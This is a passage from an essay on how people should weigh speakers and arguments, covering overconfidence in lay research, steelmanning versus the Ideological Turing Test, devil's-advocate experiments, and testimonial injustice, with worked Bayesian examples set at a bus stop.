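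Ballantyne and colleagues think people can research a question well if they have the right training, tools and feedback, but that beginners often don't notice what they lack. In an experiment by Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning, participants diagnosed imaginary patients from symptoms that were helpful but not conclusive. They started cautiously, but after a few diagnoses they became far more confident than their accuracy justified. More research doesn't always correct this overconfidence. Amateur mathematicians have spent decades trying to divide any given angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge, although Pierre Wantzel proved in the nineteenth century that no general method exists.

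*Playing the Expert* (2023) describes much lay research as "epistemic cosplay", in which people talk like experts but are repeating the views of experts they chose by their own lay judgement. The Reuters Institute (2026) discusses the problem for journalists, who also have to report on experts who disagree, and cases where relying on consensus fails.

Clear writing can make the problem worse. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes an experiment in which laypeople read arguments for medical claims. Some read versions full of technical terms, and others read versions that used familiar words instead. Readers of the easier versions agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their own judgement and felt less need to ask an expert. Both versions dealt with the same complicated issue, so the easier wording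 hadn't made it any easier to tell whether the claims were true.

Another study by Scharrer's team found similar results when it compared articles written for the public with articles written for experts. According to The Psychologist, the team's explanation is that jargon reminds readers how complicated a subject is, while an easy account makes them feel they have mastered it. The University of Cologne's *Simplified science communication via videos tempt people to overestimate their ability* reports that its researchers found the same effect with video summaries, although viewers of the simpler videos did understand the science better. Nautilus' *A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing* describes an analysis of four large surveys from the United States and Europe, spanning 30 years, which found that people with a middling knowledge of science were the most overconfident. Clear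 writing is still worthwhile, but these findings are a reason not to mistake following an explanation for being able to judge it.

### What you can still check

A novice who can't judge an argument can often still check its sources. If a writer says that a study of 15,000 people found that a drug works, you may not be able to tell whether the statistics were sound, but you can check whether the study exists, whether it had that many participants, and whether its authors concluded that the drug works. In Goldman's terms, these are statements outside the experts' domain. One of Alexander's readers, who was not a fitness expert, used a similar method on a popular author of fitness books and found mistakes in his arithmetic.

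Checking a speaker's sources mainly gives you evidence about the speaker. Suppose careful speakers misreport 5% of their sources and careless speakers 40%, and you think a speaker is equally likely to be either. If you look up three of her sources and she reported all of them correctly, the probability that she is careful rises to 80%. If she misreported one, it falls to 24%. It is better to choose the three yourself, because she may have taken more care over the sources she expects people to look up.

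A writer can cite sources accurately and still be wrong, because she may have chosen them selectively or drawn a conclusion they don't support. To guard against this, you can look for a recent review of the whole subject by people with no stake in the answer, and see whether it mentions her sources and what it says about them.

Suppose you are waiting for a bus abroad, and your friend shows you a timetable in a language you can't read. She says the small print means there is one more bus tonight. You can't check her translation, but you can check whether the timetable is for this year and covers your stop. If it expired in March, it doesn't matter whether she translated the small print correctly.

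## Do you need to understand what your partner really thinks?

Suppose you and your friend disagree about whether the last bus has gone, and each of you can follow any argument the other might make. You could look for the best arguments on both sides, wherever they come from, and ignore what either of you believes. Or you could find out exactly why she thinks the bus has gone, tell her why you don't, and try to resolve the difference. Rationalist writers have argued about this choice for years, mostly by recommending or condemning three techniques.

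Steelmanning means answering a stronger version of an argument than the one the other person gave. The name is a play on "straw man", a weak version of an argument that someone attacks because it is easy to refute. Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning* (2018) distinguishes it from the principle of charity, which applies only when a remark is ambiguous. If your friend says that the bus went "at twenty to", and 11.40 makes sense but 10.40 doesn't, charity means assuming that she meant 11.40. If she clearly said 10.40, and you answer as though she had said 11.40 because that would be a better argument, you are steelmanning her.

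The economist Bryan Caplan modelled the Ideological Turing Test, or ITT, on the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass as a human. An atheist passes the ITT if he can write a defence of faith that believers think a fellow believer wrote. If he can, he presumably understands what they think.

A crux is a claim that would substantially change someone's view if they changed their mind about it. Suppose your friend is 80% sure that the last bus has gone, and 80% sure that a holiday timetable applies tonight. She would be 95% sure the bus had gone if she learned that the timetable applied, but only 20% sure if she learned that it didn't. The timetable is her crux. She is also 80% sure that the clock across the road is right, but she would be 81% sure the bus had gone if she learned that the clock was right and 76% sure if she learned that it was wrong. Convincing her that the clock is wrong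 would therefore hardly change her mind about the bus. You can't find her crux just by thinking up better arguments, because it depends on how her beliefs are connected.

### Bensinger against Davis

In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), the rationalist writer Rob Bensinger wants people to organise most arguments around learning about the subject, trying to pass each other's Ideological Turing Test (ITT) and looking for cruxes. He thinks steelmanning is useful for brainstorming but shouldn't be a standard part of arguing with someone.

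His main reason is that what a person believes is a question of fact. If your friend has made a mistake and you replace her argument with a better one, you get that fact wrong and make it harder for either of you to notice the mistake. If the better argument interests you, Bensinger would like you to say that you are changing the subject. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, who wrote that the steelman versions of his arguments rarely resemble his actual views. It is also fair to answer a weak argument if your partner is really making it. Econlib's *Strawmen, Steelmen, and Bad Faith* credits Caplan with the point that such an argument isn't a straw man.

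Bensinger objects even more strongly to "charity", because people use the word both for being friendly and for having accurate beliefs about others. You can be friendly to someone while concluding that she meant something foolish. He does want people to guard against thinking worse of their opponents than the facts justify, but he has noticed that "you're being uncharitable" is an easy way to dismiss any objection that makes your conclusion sound absurd.

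Yudkowsky agrees with him, in comments that Bensinger quotes. Yudkowsky recommends steelmanning when you have met only a poor version of an idea, such as quantum mechanics as told by the self-help author Deepak Chopra, and wonder what a serious version would be. In a respectful conversation, he would only offer it. You could tell your friend that you reject her reason for a claim but accept the claim for a different reason, and ask whether that is enough to move on. She may say no. Suppose you both think the bus has gone, she because of the holiday timetable and you because the electronic board is blank. You agree about tonight, but if she is right about the holiday, there may be no early bus tomorrow either.

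Davis wrote *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* in reply to Bensinger. He sees little point in practising for the ITT because he usually cares more about the world than about other people's beliefs. He admits that he couldn't pass as a believer in Islam or extrasensory perception and counts this as a real gap in his knowledge, but he doesn't have time to fill it and already has strong reasons to doubt both. He also doesn't want people to have to pass his own ITT before they criticise him, since that would make it harder for them to tell him about his mistakes.

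Davis thinks that anyone who wants to learn will steelman without being told to. If a critic's objection to one of his ideas is flawed, but a repaired version would expose a serious weakness, Davis learns nothing by rebutting the original. He compares this to programming, where he often accepts a colleague's suggested change to his code with some changes of his own. Programmers do this so routinely that they have no special name for it.

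In a later comment, Davis complains that the rationalists reversed their advice without a good reason. In 2008, the blogger Steven Kaas told people who wanted to produce truth to "fix your opponents' arguments for them". By 2017, Yudkowsky was reminding people that he and Karnofsky had both publicly said steelmanning was bad. Davis objects that Kaas gave a reason, while Yudkowsky only cited himself and Karnofsky. This is unfair to Yudkowsky. Relying on names alone would be a failing in a community that prides itself on judging arguments and not authorities, but he went straight on to give his reasons. He said that steelmen are usually weaker than the real argument, and that if someone has no good argument, it is false to pretend she has one.

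### Strengthening what you haven't understood

In a comment on *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, a reader asked how anyone could steelman an idea without understanding it first. Davis partly agreed, saying that if you think you would do very badly on someone's ITT, you should admit that you don't get it and leave the argument alone. But he thinks understanding usually comes in degrees. He can often follow a comment that he could never have written, and he would rather take whatever is useful from it than practise imitating its author.

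Another reader thought Davis underestimated how much gets lost when one person explains her views to another. Suppose someone has five arguments for her position. She leaves out one because it seems too obvious to mention, and two more because they are complicated or she has forgotten them. You hear the other two and misunderstand both slightly. If you then try to improve those two, you may make them worse, because you don't know what made them strong.

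Suppose you and a friend are at the bus stop, and your credence that the last bus has gone is 0.4. Your friend says, "It must have gone. The pub's dark." This seems a weak argument to you, because the pub doesn't control the buses, so you try to improve it. Perhaps she means that it is late, and that buses tend to stop at about the time pubs close. You estimate that the pub would be dark 90% of the time if the last bus had gone and 60% of the time if it hadn't. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises your credence to 0.5. You tell her that she has a point, but that plenty of buses run after closing time.

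Her actual argument relied on the barman going home on the last bus every night, which she assumed you knew. The pub is dark and he isn't at the stop, so he has probably caught it. Suppose you would find the pub dark and the barman missing 90% of the time if the bus had gone, but only 5% of the time if it hadn't, because he is occasionally ill or gets a lift. The likelihood ratio is 18, and your credence should be 0.92. You could already see that he wasn't there, but you didn't know it mattered. Your steelman was better than the argument you thought you had heard, but much worse than hers.

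You could have avoided this by asking, "You mean because it's so late?" Davis accepts that people who think they are steelmanning sometimes produce worse arguments, and says they should then try the ITT. But he regards the ITT as a remedy for unusual cases, and nothing in the example would have warned you that you were in one. That is a good reason to check your understanding more often than he suggests, but not to learn to pass as your friend, since she could have corrected you in a sentence.

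Steelmanning can also find something useful that a faithful summary would miss. *In favor of steelmanning* (2023) gives the example of someone who doesn't much like dogs. He is feeling sad, and a friend tells him to get one. If he tried to pass her ITT, he might concentrate on what she said about how joyful dogs are, which doesn't appeal to him. But she also mentioned that her dog lies next to her and makes the house feel less empty, and this makes him realise that he should get a cat. He has learned something from her without finding a better version of her view, which was that he should get a dog.

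The same essay recommends staying close to the ITT while you are talking to someone and steelmanning afterwards, on your own. It also points out that a steelman is what its builder considers the strongest version of a view, so you should present it as yours, not hers. One reader asked why you would invent a stronger version when you could look one up. Looking one up is often better for a well-known position, because its supporters have had longer to improve it, but you couldn't have done that for the barman's view.

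Much of the disagreement is about conversations with different purposes. One reader recommended strong arguments for finding the truth and understanding people for persuading them, and said that steelmanning is best for positions rather than for people. If your friend wants to leave the bus stop because she is cold, an excellent argument that the bus is coming may not keep her there.

The same reader suspected that Bensinger, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky were annoyed by people who claimed to be answering them but were really answering whatever version of their position seemed strongest. If so, their complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that it's wrong to look for the strongest argument for a view you reject.

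### The Rapoport rules

Some of Davis's readers defended the ITT on the ground that it creates goodwill, because people cooperate more once you have shown that you care what they think. Davis replied that if this is its real function, nobody should recommend it as a technique for reasoning. The Rapoport rules, named after the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, openly combine the two aims. Before you criticise someone's position, you should:

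1. restate it so clearly and fairly that she wishes she had put it that way herself;
2. list the points on which you agree, especially any that most people wouldn't accept;
3. mention anything you have learned from her.

Only then may you say a word against it.

The first rule is harder to satisfy than the ITT because your partner has to prefer your version of her argument to her own. It resembles steelmanning, except that she decides whether you have improved the argument. Your remarks about closing time wouldn't have satisfied the rule, since your friend wouldn't have thanked you for them.

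The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026), in *The Ethics of Argument (with special reference to the Rapoport Rules)*, thinks the most natural defence of the rules is Kantian, because following them shows respect for the person you are criticising. They may also help you persuade people, because readers are more likely to trust and like a fair critic. And sharing the rules may solve a collective action problem by letting all debaters stop mocking at once. If mockery wins applause, each debater has a reason to mock, even if all would prefer that nobody did.

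Respect and applause have little to do with whether a claim is true, but Davis should accept another reason for the first rule. A long argument against a position does no good if nobody holds it, as ANZSOG's *How to disagree* (2026) explains in its summary of Sunstein's work. The second rule can also save time, because if you and your friend establish that you both trust the clock, you don't need to discuss it.

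Sunstein defends only a presumption in favour of the rules, in academic writing, judicial opinions and legal briefs. A preliminary bow makes little sense if someone has made an obvious mistake of logic or fact, misrepresented others or argued in bad faith. Some audiences enjoy arguments that "slash and burn" and find them more persuasive, and he accepts that such arguments have a place even when the goal is to find the truth. In *How to Disagree* (2026), he says much depends on the speaker's goals and confidence and on the occasion.

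### Must your partner mean it?

All these techniques assume that your partner has a view to understand. But suppose your friend argues that the bus has gone, answers all your objections, and then tells you she was only trying out the argument and has no idea whether the bus has gone. It isn't obvious that you have lost anything, though you might feel cheated.

In *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, the philosopher Matthew Chrisman (2022) distinguishes two things we might want from a speaker. Expressive sincerity means believing what you say. Discursive integrity means taking responsibility for what you say by defending or modifying it when other people aren't convinced.

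Chrisman traces these ideals to two accounts of what speech is for. Locke held that words stand for ideas in the speaker's mind, so for him the worst thing a speaker can do is misrepresent them. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce held that someone who asserts a claim makes herself liable to a penalty if it turns out to be false. On Peirce's account, a speaker fails if she won't answer for what she has said, because nobody can then safely use it as a step in further reasoning. Chrisman thinks both accounts probably capture something important.

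People who have one of these virtues usually have the other, but Chrisman mentions people who meet any disagreement with "Well, it's just my opinion", or with a personal attack. They may be entirely sincere, but you can't take the discussion any further with them. He also knows philosophers who will defend a claim for as long as anyone will listen, but leave him unsure whether they believe it. The creationist teacher who taught evolution was like these philosophers, since she could have given her pupils the evidence for it.

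Chrisman doubts that insincerity is the main problem with political debate. A politician could mean every word and still refuse to explain how his plan would work. Integrity is more useful than sincerity to someone who wants to learn whether the plan is good, because a politician with integrity gives support for it that others can examine. Sincerity matters more when you have to predict what the politician will do. Chrisman mentions the philosopher Mark Lance's example of a politician who justifies his statements well and retracts them when he meets a good objection. This politician doesn't act on his statements because he doesn't believe them, so you might regret voting for him even if you learned a lot from debating with him.

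### Devil's advocates

A devil's advocate argues against a view because someone has asked her to. Committees use one when everybody seems to agree too quickly. If only the arguments matter, a devil's advocate should be as useful as someone who makes the same arguments and believes them.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes a test of this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Groups of four sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer, but the messages they received came from a program. They had to choose one of eight levels of compensation, from $75,000 or less to more than $525,000, and everyone started below $150,000. The program told each participant that two of the others agreed with her. The third either agreed too, argued for high compensation because that was his real opinion, or argued for it because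 the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The real dissenter and the devil's advocate used exactly the same arguments.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a real dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in favour of their original position. Nemeth concludes that the technique does the opposite of what people want. But she compared it with real dissent, so her result doesn't show that a devil's advocate is worse than no opposition.

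A second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether it would help if the group knew what the advocate really thought. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again by computer. One member was an accomplice who typed the same script every time. In some groups she was a real dissenter. In the others she was a devil's advocate, and the group either didn't know her own opinion, knew that she disagreed with what she was arguing, or knew that she believed it. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the real dissenter thought of more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced any of the devil's advocates. It made no difference whether the group knew the advocate's opinion, or what that opinion was.

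This result is a problem for both sides of the debate about belief. The arguments were identical, so if participants had responded only to arguments, the real dissenter would have had no advantage. But the third advocate believed what she was saying, and everyone knew it, so her belief wasn't enough. She differed from the real dissenter only in that someone had asked her to argue. Nemeth suggests that people don't treat a role-player as an opponent they might persuade. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. In Chrisman's terms, listeners may doubt that an advocate will stand by her claims or give them up, whatever she privately thinks. The experiment doesn't test that explanation directly, and because it used a fixed script, no advocate could win people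 over by answering their objections.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared real disagreement with a devil's advocate as ways to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supports the option they already favour. In the study, 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations worked in groups of three. In some groups, all three members favoured the same option beforehand, and in others, one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement reduced the bias more than a devil's advocate did. An earlier paper by Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) reports that advocates do reduce the bias, though by less than real disagreement does.

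Real dissenters can help even when they are wrong. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. They divided the information so that group members could identify the best candidate only by pooling what they knew. The table shows how often groups succeeded.

| Opinions before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
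|---|---|
| Everyone preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all of them were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one of them was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

The groups that disagreed talked for about 70% longer and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 54% in the groups that agreed. Members of one unanimous group named the candidate they all preferred and stopped, without exchanging any information. When everyone was wrong, the dissenters' false beliefs seem to have helped mainly by making groups discuss the candidates more thoroughly, which brought out more evidence. Once the researchers allowed for how much each group had said about the best candidate, disagreement made almost no further difference.

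The benefit isn't guaranteed. In a similar experiment in 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus found that groups chose the best option 12% of the time when members had conflicting information, and 24% of the time when all members had reason to prefer the same wrong option. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think their own test was sounder because they controlled directly for who disagreed before the discussion.

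Devil's advocates may also be more useful than Nemeth thinks. Roberto (2012), in *Devil's Advocates*, reports an experiment in which he and his colleagues had groups solve a murder mystery by combining clues. Groups with a member assigned to question assumptions did much better than those without one. Nemeth compared devil's advocates with real dissenters instead, so both could be right. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups became less inclined to keep putting money into a failing choice when their members really disagreed and also used a devil's advocate.

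These experiments show that people think harder about an argument, and groups share more of what they know, when they take the disagreement to be real. So even someone who cares only about the support for a claim has a reason to care whether her partners disagree with her. None of the experiments shows that an argument is better evidence when the speaker believes it. In Nemeth's experiments, the same words supported the same conclusion, whoever typed them.

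If you and your friend both think the last bus has gone, you could ask her to argue that it hasn't, which is probably better than just agreeing. But if a man at the other end of the shelter is still waiting, it would be better to ask him why.

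## What do people in a discussion owe each other as speakers?

Suppose you ask the man at the other end of the shelter why he is still waiting, and he says a driver told him this afternoon that there would be a late bus. You could answer, "Can you prove that?" The thesis seems to recommend asking for support in this way. But he has only his memory of the conversation to offer, and he may feel you have called him a liar.

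The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote in 1979 that not being believed is "an insult and it may be an injury". Malcolm (2016), in *How to Insult and Compliment a Testifier*, thinks this depends on the hearer's reasons. Suppose a friend who checked the club's website yesterday tells you that your team plays on 7 September, but you know that the club moved the match to the 8th this morning. You can reject what she says without insulting her, since she was honest and took reasonable care. You insult her if you reject it because you think she is lying or is bad at finding things out. Malcolm thinks this can be a slight even when you have good grounds. If a friend who often invents facts to sound clever tells you that einsteinium is a synthetic element, you may be justified in doubting him, but your doubt still reflects badly on him.

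If disbelief can insult people, and we have a moral reason not to insult them, it seems to follow that we sometimes have a moral reason to believe them. Malcolm examines this argument in *Testimonial Insult* and notes the common objection that nobody can base a belief on a moral reason. If a man tells you the bus will be late, the objection goes, you can't make yourself believe him just to spare his feelings. *How can beliefs wrong* (2020) discusses a similar objection, but holds that believing people inferior because of their race or sex insults them even if you never show it.

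You can respect the man by judging his word fairly, whether or not you believe him. Fricker (2007) argues in *Testimonial Injustice* that a hearer should match the credibility she gives a speaker to the evidence that he is telling the truth. On this view, you owe the man the same judgment you should make if you only wanted to know about the bus.

### When prejudice lowers a speaker's credibility

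Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. In one of her examples, from the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Tom Ripley murdered her fiancé, Dickie Greenleaf. Dickie's father dismisses her suspicion by saying "there's female intuition, and then there are facts".

Fricker's main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. A court in Alabama in 1935 tries Tom Robinson, a young black man, for raping a white girl. Whoever beat the girl led with his left fist, and Robinson's left arm has been useless since a childhood accident. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. Fricker stresses that the jurors' prejudice is so deep that they sincerely believe he is guilty.

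Fricker thinks a hearer can misjudge a speaker without doing him an injustice. In her example, a philosopher looks a man up online and discounts his opinion about ethics because she takes him for a medic, when he is actually an ethicist in a medical department. Fricker thinks this is no injustice, even if the search was careless, because the mistake wasn't morally bad. Perrine argues that prejudice isn't necessary for the kind of harm Fricker describes, which depends on whether something seriously interferes with a speaker's ability to give others knowledge. Fricker's account is more useful for deciding whom to blame, but a speaker whose warning about a gas leak is ignored may not care whether the hearer was prejudiced or careless.

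### Judging the content instead

The thesis seems to solve this problem. If the jurors had ignored who Robinson was and considered only the evidence about the left fist, they would have acquitted him. Bondy (2010), in *Argumentative Injustice*, gives the example of academic journals that hide authors' names from referees so that referees judge only the arguments.

Hiding the name works well when everything the referee needs is on the page. In conversation you usually know who is speaking, and Bondy argues that prejudice can then affect how you judge the argument itself. People often challenge a step in an argument because it feels wrong, and that feeling may come from their opinion of the speaker. If a brilliant professor draws a conclusion that doesn't seem to follow, you may assume it does follow. You might look much harder for a gap in the same argument if it came from someone you expected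 to reason badly.

Robinson's trial shows the same problem. He had run away from the girl's house, and the prosecutor asked why he was scared if he had a clear conscience. The jurors didn't need to trust Robinson to know that he had run, but their prejudice affected how they interpreted it.

Bondy recommends "metadistrust", or distrusting your own inclination to trust or doubt members of stereotyped groups. You can use this to decide when to be careful, but not how far to correct yourself. It might help to ask whether you would have accepted the same argument from someone else. Bondy also accepts that some biases are justified. If you know that someone is a con man, for example, you can ignore his financial advice even if he complains that you are biased against him.

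### When the speaker is the only source

You can't disregard the speaker when only she could know whether what she says is true. *When Logic Meets Politics* (Govier, 1993) describes a woman in her early seventies who hiked, skied and volunteered for several groups until a lingering flu left her exhausted. Her doctor assumed that old people sit around the house all day and advised her to watch less television. The doctor hardly noticed that she was reporting an illness and took her to be grumbling out of boredom.

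Pain is an even clearer case, because there may be nothing for anyone else to find. Suppose a doctor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient is in severe pain. Patients like her report severe pain 90% of the time when they have it and 10% when they don't. A scan finds a cause in 20% of people with such pain and never in anyone else, and the result doesn't affect what patients say. This patient reports severe pain, but her scan finds nothing.

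Her statement has a likelihood ratio of 9. The clear scan has a ratio of 0.8, because 80% of people in severe pain would have one too. Multiplying these gives odds of 7.2 to 1, or a probability of 88%. A prejudiced doctor might think that women of her age say this 60% of the time when it isn't true, which would reduce her statement's ratio to 1.5.

| How the doctor treats the patient's word | Credence that she is in severe pain |
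|---|---|
| Gives it the weight it deserves | 88% |
| Discounts it because of prejudice | 55% |
| Ignores it and considers only the scan | 44% |

The doctor who ignores the patient's word on principle ends up further from the right answer than the prejudiced one.

The same difficulty arises with what happens in private. In 1991, the law professor Anita Hill told American senators that Clarence Thomas, a nominee to the Supreme Court, had sexually harassed her. Thomas denied it, and the Senate confirmed him. Govier uses the case to test general standards for judging what people say about their own experience. If hearers counted only evidence beyond the two people's word, they would dismiss nearly every complaint about what happened between two people alone. That rule would always favour the person who denies the complaint, though it may sound neutral. Hearers can still ask for details, compare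 what each person has said at different times, and consider what each had to gain or lose by speaking.

### Who has to give proof?

Govier sets out a standard that most people would find reasonable. In simplified form, you have good reason to accept what a speaker says about her experience if:

1. she is really asserting it, and not joking or just letting off steam;
2. she is sincere;
3. she is competent to judge such things;
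4. you have no compelling evidence against it.

The standard doesn't mention age, race or sex, but prejudice can affect how a hearer applies each part of it. The doctor in Govier's example went wrong on the first part. A judge might go wrong on the second when deciding whether to believe a Tamil refugee who says that the police in his country tortured him and killed his brother. The judge knows little about the man or his country, but rejects his story because a boatload of Tamil refugees once lied about where they had sailed from.

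The fourth step can go wrong even if the hearer thinks well of the speaker. Govier imagines a young man who says that boys in his playground used physical strength to establish dominance. A woman who went to an all-girls school can't believe him, because nothing like that happened around her. His experience is worth hearing about because it differs from hers, but that also makes his account seem unlikely to her.

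Govier wants to keep general standards, sees no reasonable alternative to them, and wants guidelines for applying them. This seems right, since a rule to believe everyone wouldn't help when two people contradict each other.

Hearers can also be unfair by demanding proof only from some people. Suppose Nora and Paul each submit 100 expense claims, of which 90 are genuine. Receipts survive for 60% of each person's genuine expenses, and neither forges any. Their manager takes Paul's word but asks Nora for receipts. He pays all of Paul's claims, including the 10 false ones. He pays only 54 of Nora's and refuses the other 46, although 36 of those are genuine.

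Paul would also have been missing 46 receipts if anyone had asked him for them, so Nora's missing receipts don't prove that the manager was right to suspect her, though he may think they do. The refugee is in a worse position than Nora, because the police who tortured him are unlikely to give him a document confirming it.

### The cost of asking

Many theorists of argument think speakers should defend their claims when asked. Stevens (2025), in *Standing Norms in Argumentation*, quotes a rule to this effect from pragma-dialectics, an influential theory of how people can settle disagreements reasonably. Without such a rule, a speaker could make a false claim in ten seconds and leave listeners to spend ten minutes refuting it.

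A question that takes ten seconds to ask can take ten minutes to answer, so someone who spent an hour asking such questions would create sixty hours of work. In *Obligated to Respond*, an essay from September 2025, the rationalist writer Duncan Sabien disputes the common claim that you can simply ignore a comment online. He argues that if you don't reply to a public challenge, some of the audience will conclude that you have no answer, which hurts your reputation.

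Sabien doesn't object to people putting this pressure on an author, as long as they admit it. If they don't mean to, they can say something like "feel free to skip this if it would take too long". One reader replied that it is a rare achievement for a group to say what they think without calculating the social effects. If everyone starts guessing how others will react, and how others expect them to react, it may become hard to tell what anyone means. That is a reasonable worry about elaborate tact, but a weak objection to adding one sentence.

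You can't always tell from a question's wording whether it is fair. Suppose you tell a man in a bus shelter that the last bus has gone, he asks how you know, and you point to the timetable. If he reads it and says you looked at the summer column by mistake, he is making good use of your answer. If he doesn't look at it, but asks how you know the timetable is genuine, and then how you know who printed it, he may just be trying to wear you down. You could ask him what would change his mind. If he can't think of anything, you have no reason to keep answering.

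It also matters whether someone asks for the same proof from people he agrees with, which the manager didn't do. Even a sincere question can be unreasonable if it would take you an hour to answer and the person asking could look it up in a minute. You can decline to answer, though you shouldn't expect him to be convinced.

### Who may make an argument?

Some questions are unfair because of who is asking. Stevens discusses what philosophers call standing, which can make the same act acceptable from one person but not from another. If a small child drops litter in the park, her father should tell her to pick it up, but an acquaintance should usually leave it to him. In another of her examples, a couple on a bus are arguing about who should empty the dishwasher. A passenger who has overheard enough to judge has no business telling them whose turn it is, even if he is right.

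Stevens thinks that rules against such interference protect privacy and people's freedom to run their own lives. They also help make friendships special, because a close friend may comment on your bad moods when other people may not. She says that theories of argument tend to leave out these rules because the theories let people explore anything that might be relevant.

She illustrates the danger with a professor and a student discussing whether marriage is a good institution. Suppose both have failing marriages, each knows about the other's, and either marriage might be a useful example. If people may raise anything relevant, each may mention the other's marriage. But the professor has power over the student's career, so the student won't dare to, and in practice only the professor gains any freedom from the rule.

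Stevens therefore wants people to weigh how likely a line of questioning is to produce relevant reasons, and how important those would be, against the harm it might do before they pursue it. She thinks the student should be able to say that the professor has no business discussing her marriage. Textbooks might call this poisoning the well, a supposed fallacy in which you rule out in advance what someone has to say. Stevens denies that it is always a fallacy, because the student may have a good reason to keep the subject out of the discussion.

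This has no bearing on whether the professor's argument is good. Stevens says the student may block the example however illuminating it would be. She also describes a scene from the film *Eat Drink Man Woman* in which Jia-Jen says her estranged sister has no right to comment on her life, because they are no longer close. The sister accepts this but doesn't change her opinion. People who know that some arguments were kept out of a discussion for reasons like these might forget that nobody has answered them, which is the same mistake as hearing that a coin landed heads five times and forgetting that it may also have landed tails.

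Another kind of standing depends on what a person is in a position to know. In an example Stevens takes from earlier writers, someone tells a grandfather to keep out of a debate about going to war because he is too old to have to fight. If not having to fight makes him biased, that may count against his opinion. But as with other personal attacks, it doesn't count against an argument you can check for yourself.

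Stevens accepts that some rules about standing are unjust, such as a rule that women may not question what men say. Her case is most convincing when the rules protect privacy. She also wants them to protect legitimate authority from questioning by people without a comparable position. This is riskier, because a mistake by someone in authority can hurt many people who aren't allowed to question it. Stevens adds that standing can bring a duty to speak. If somebody ought to raise your drinking with you, and only your closest friends may, then perhaps they should.

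### Does finding the truth require trust?

Sabien thinks good discussions depend on people trusting one another. In another essay from 2025, he compares groups of friends who help each other without keeping track of who owes what with groups who split every bill to the last penny. He thinks expectations of good or bad treatment are often self-fulfilling. Someone who expects hostility may take a clumsy remark as an insult, reply sharply, and provoke the hostility he expected.

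Sabien uses a game called a stag hunt to explain why trust is valuable and risky. Each player can spend 2 units of food to catch a rabbit worth 3, or spend 5 on a joint hunt for a stag. If everyone joins the hunt, each gets back 10, a gain of 5 instead of 1. If even one player goes after a rabbit, the others lose the 5 they spent. A player with only 5 units left might reasonably refuse to join. Sabien then criticises Davis by name, because he thinks Davis's advice about discussion suits a world of liars and thieves but prevents people from building anything better.

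Davis replied in January 2026 that Sabien was confusing two kinds of situation. People who share a kitchen have partly conflicting interests, because each would like someone else to wash the dishes, so they need to trust each other to do their share. But there is only one right answer to when the next bus will come. If you tell Davis that the timetable says six minutes, he will believe you because he expects your statement to depend on the facts, just as a barometer's reading depends on the air pressure. Aumann's theorem implies that ideal reasoners who share a prior would reach agreement in the same way, without any goodwill.

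Davis thinks that trying to cooperate can make people less accurate. In his example, Jade and Ruby look at a series of grey objects. Jade wrongly sees 20% of them as green, and Ruby wrongly sees 20% as red. They argue, and someone advises them to be more cooperative. Ruby then asks Jade to see things her way whenever Jade denies that an object is red, and Jade does the same about green. They end up agreeing that 20% of the objects are green and 20% are red. If there are 100 objects and they were wrong about different ones, each goes from 20 mistakes to 40. Davis says that Jade should have refused to give way and suggested checking the objects against colour samples.

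The example shows that people can reach agreement by adopting each other's mistakes, but it doesn't show that trust is to blame. Ruby never mistakes grey for green, and Jade never mistakes grey for red. If Jade had trusted Ruby about green, and Ruby had trusted Jade about red, both would have been right about every object. They went wrong because each deferred to the other on the one colour the other couldn't judge. Davis recognises that Sabien tells people to try to see more of what is true, not to agree for the sake of agreeing, but replies that this advice, though correct, doesn't tell anyone how to do it.

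One reader objected more fundamentally that reporting your beliefs honestly is itself a way of cooperating. Two real opponents would have no reason to share what they knew or to avoid deceiving each other. Davis's comparison leaves this out, because a barometer can't decide to mislead him. Another reader pointed out that two honest people can fail to agree if one wrongly distrusts the other. If you think the man in the shelter lies to strangers about bus times, you will learn nothing from him, even if he is honest.

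Davis is right about how to treat a statement once you have heard it, but how you treat people can affect what they tell you. Suppose your friend reads the bus timetable on 60 evenings out of 100, and is then right 95% of the time. On the other 40 she guesses, and is right 60% of the time. If she can admit to guessing without being laughed at, you will know when to check the timetable yourself. If she is afraid you will laugh at her, she may say every night that she has read it, and you will have to give whatever she tells you a credence of 81%.

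## What do experiments show about how people weigh speakers and arguments?

In the calculations about your friend and the timetable, you know how often she guesses and do the arithmetic correctly. Real listeners rarely do either. To study what people do instead, psychologists change the speaker or the argument and measure how far listeners change their minds. They have also tested whether groups do better when members share their opinions, their confidence or their reasons.

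### When the outcome affects you

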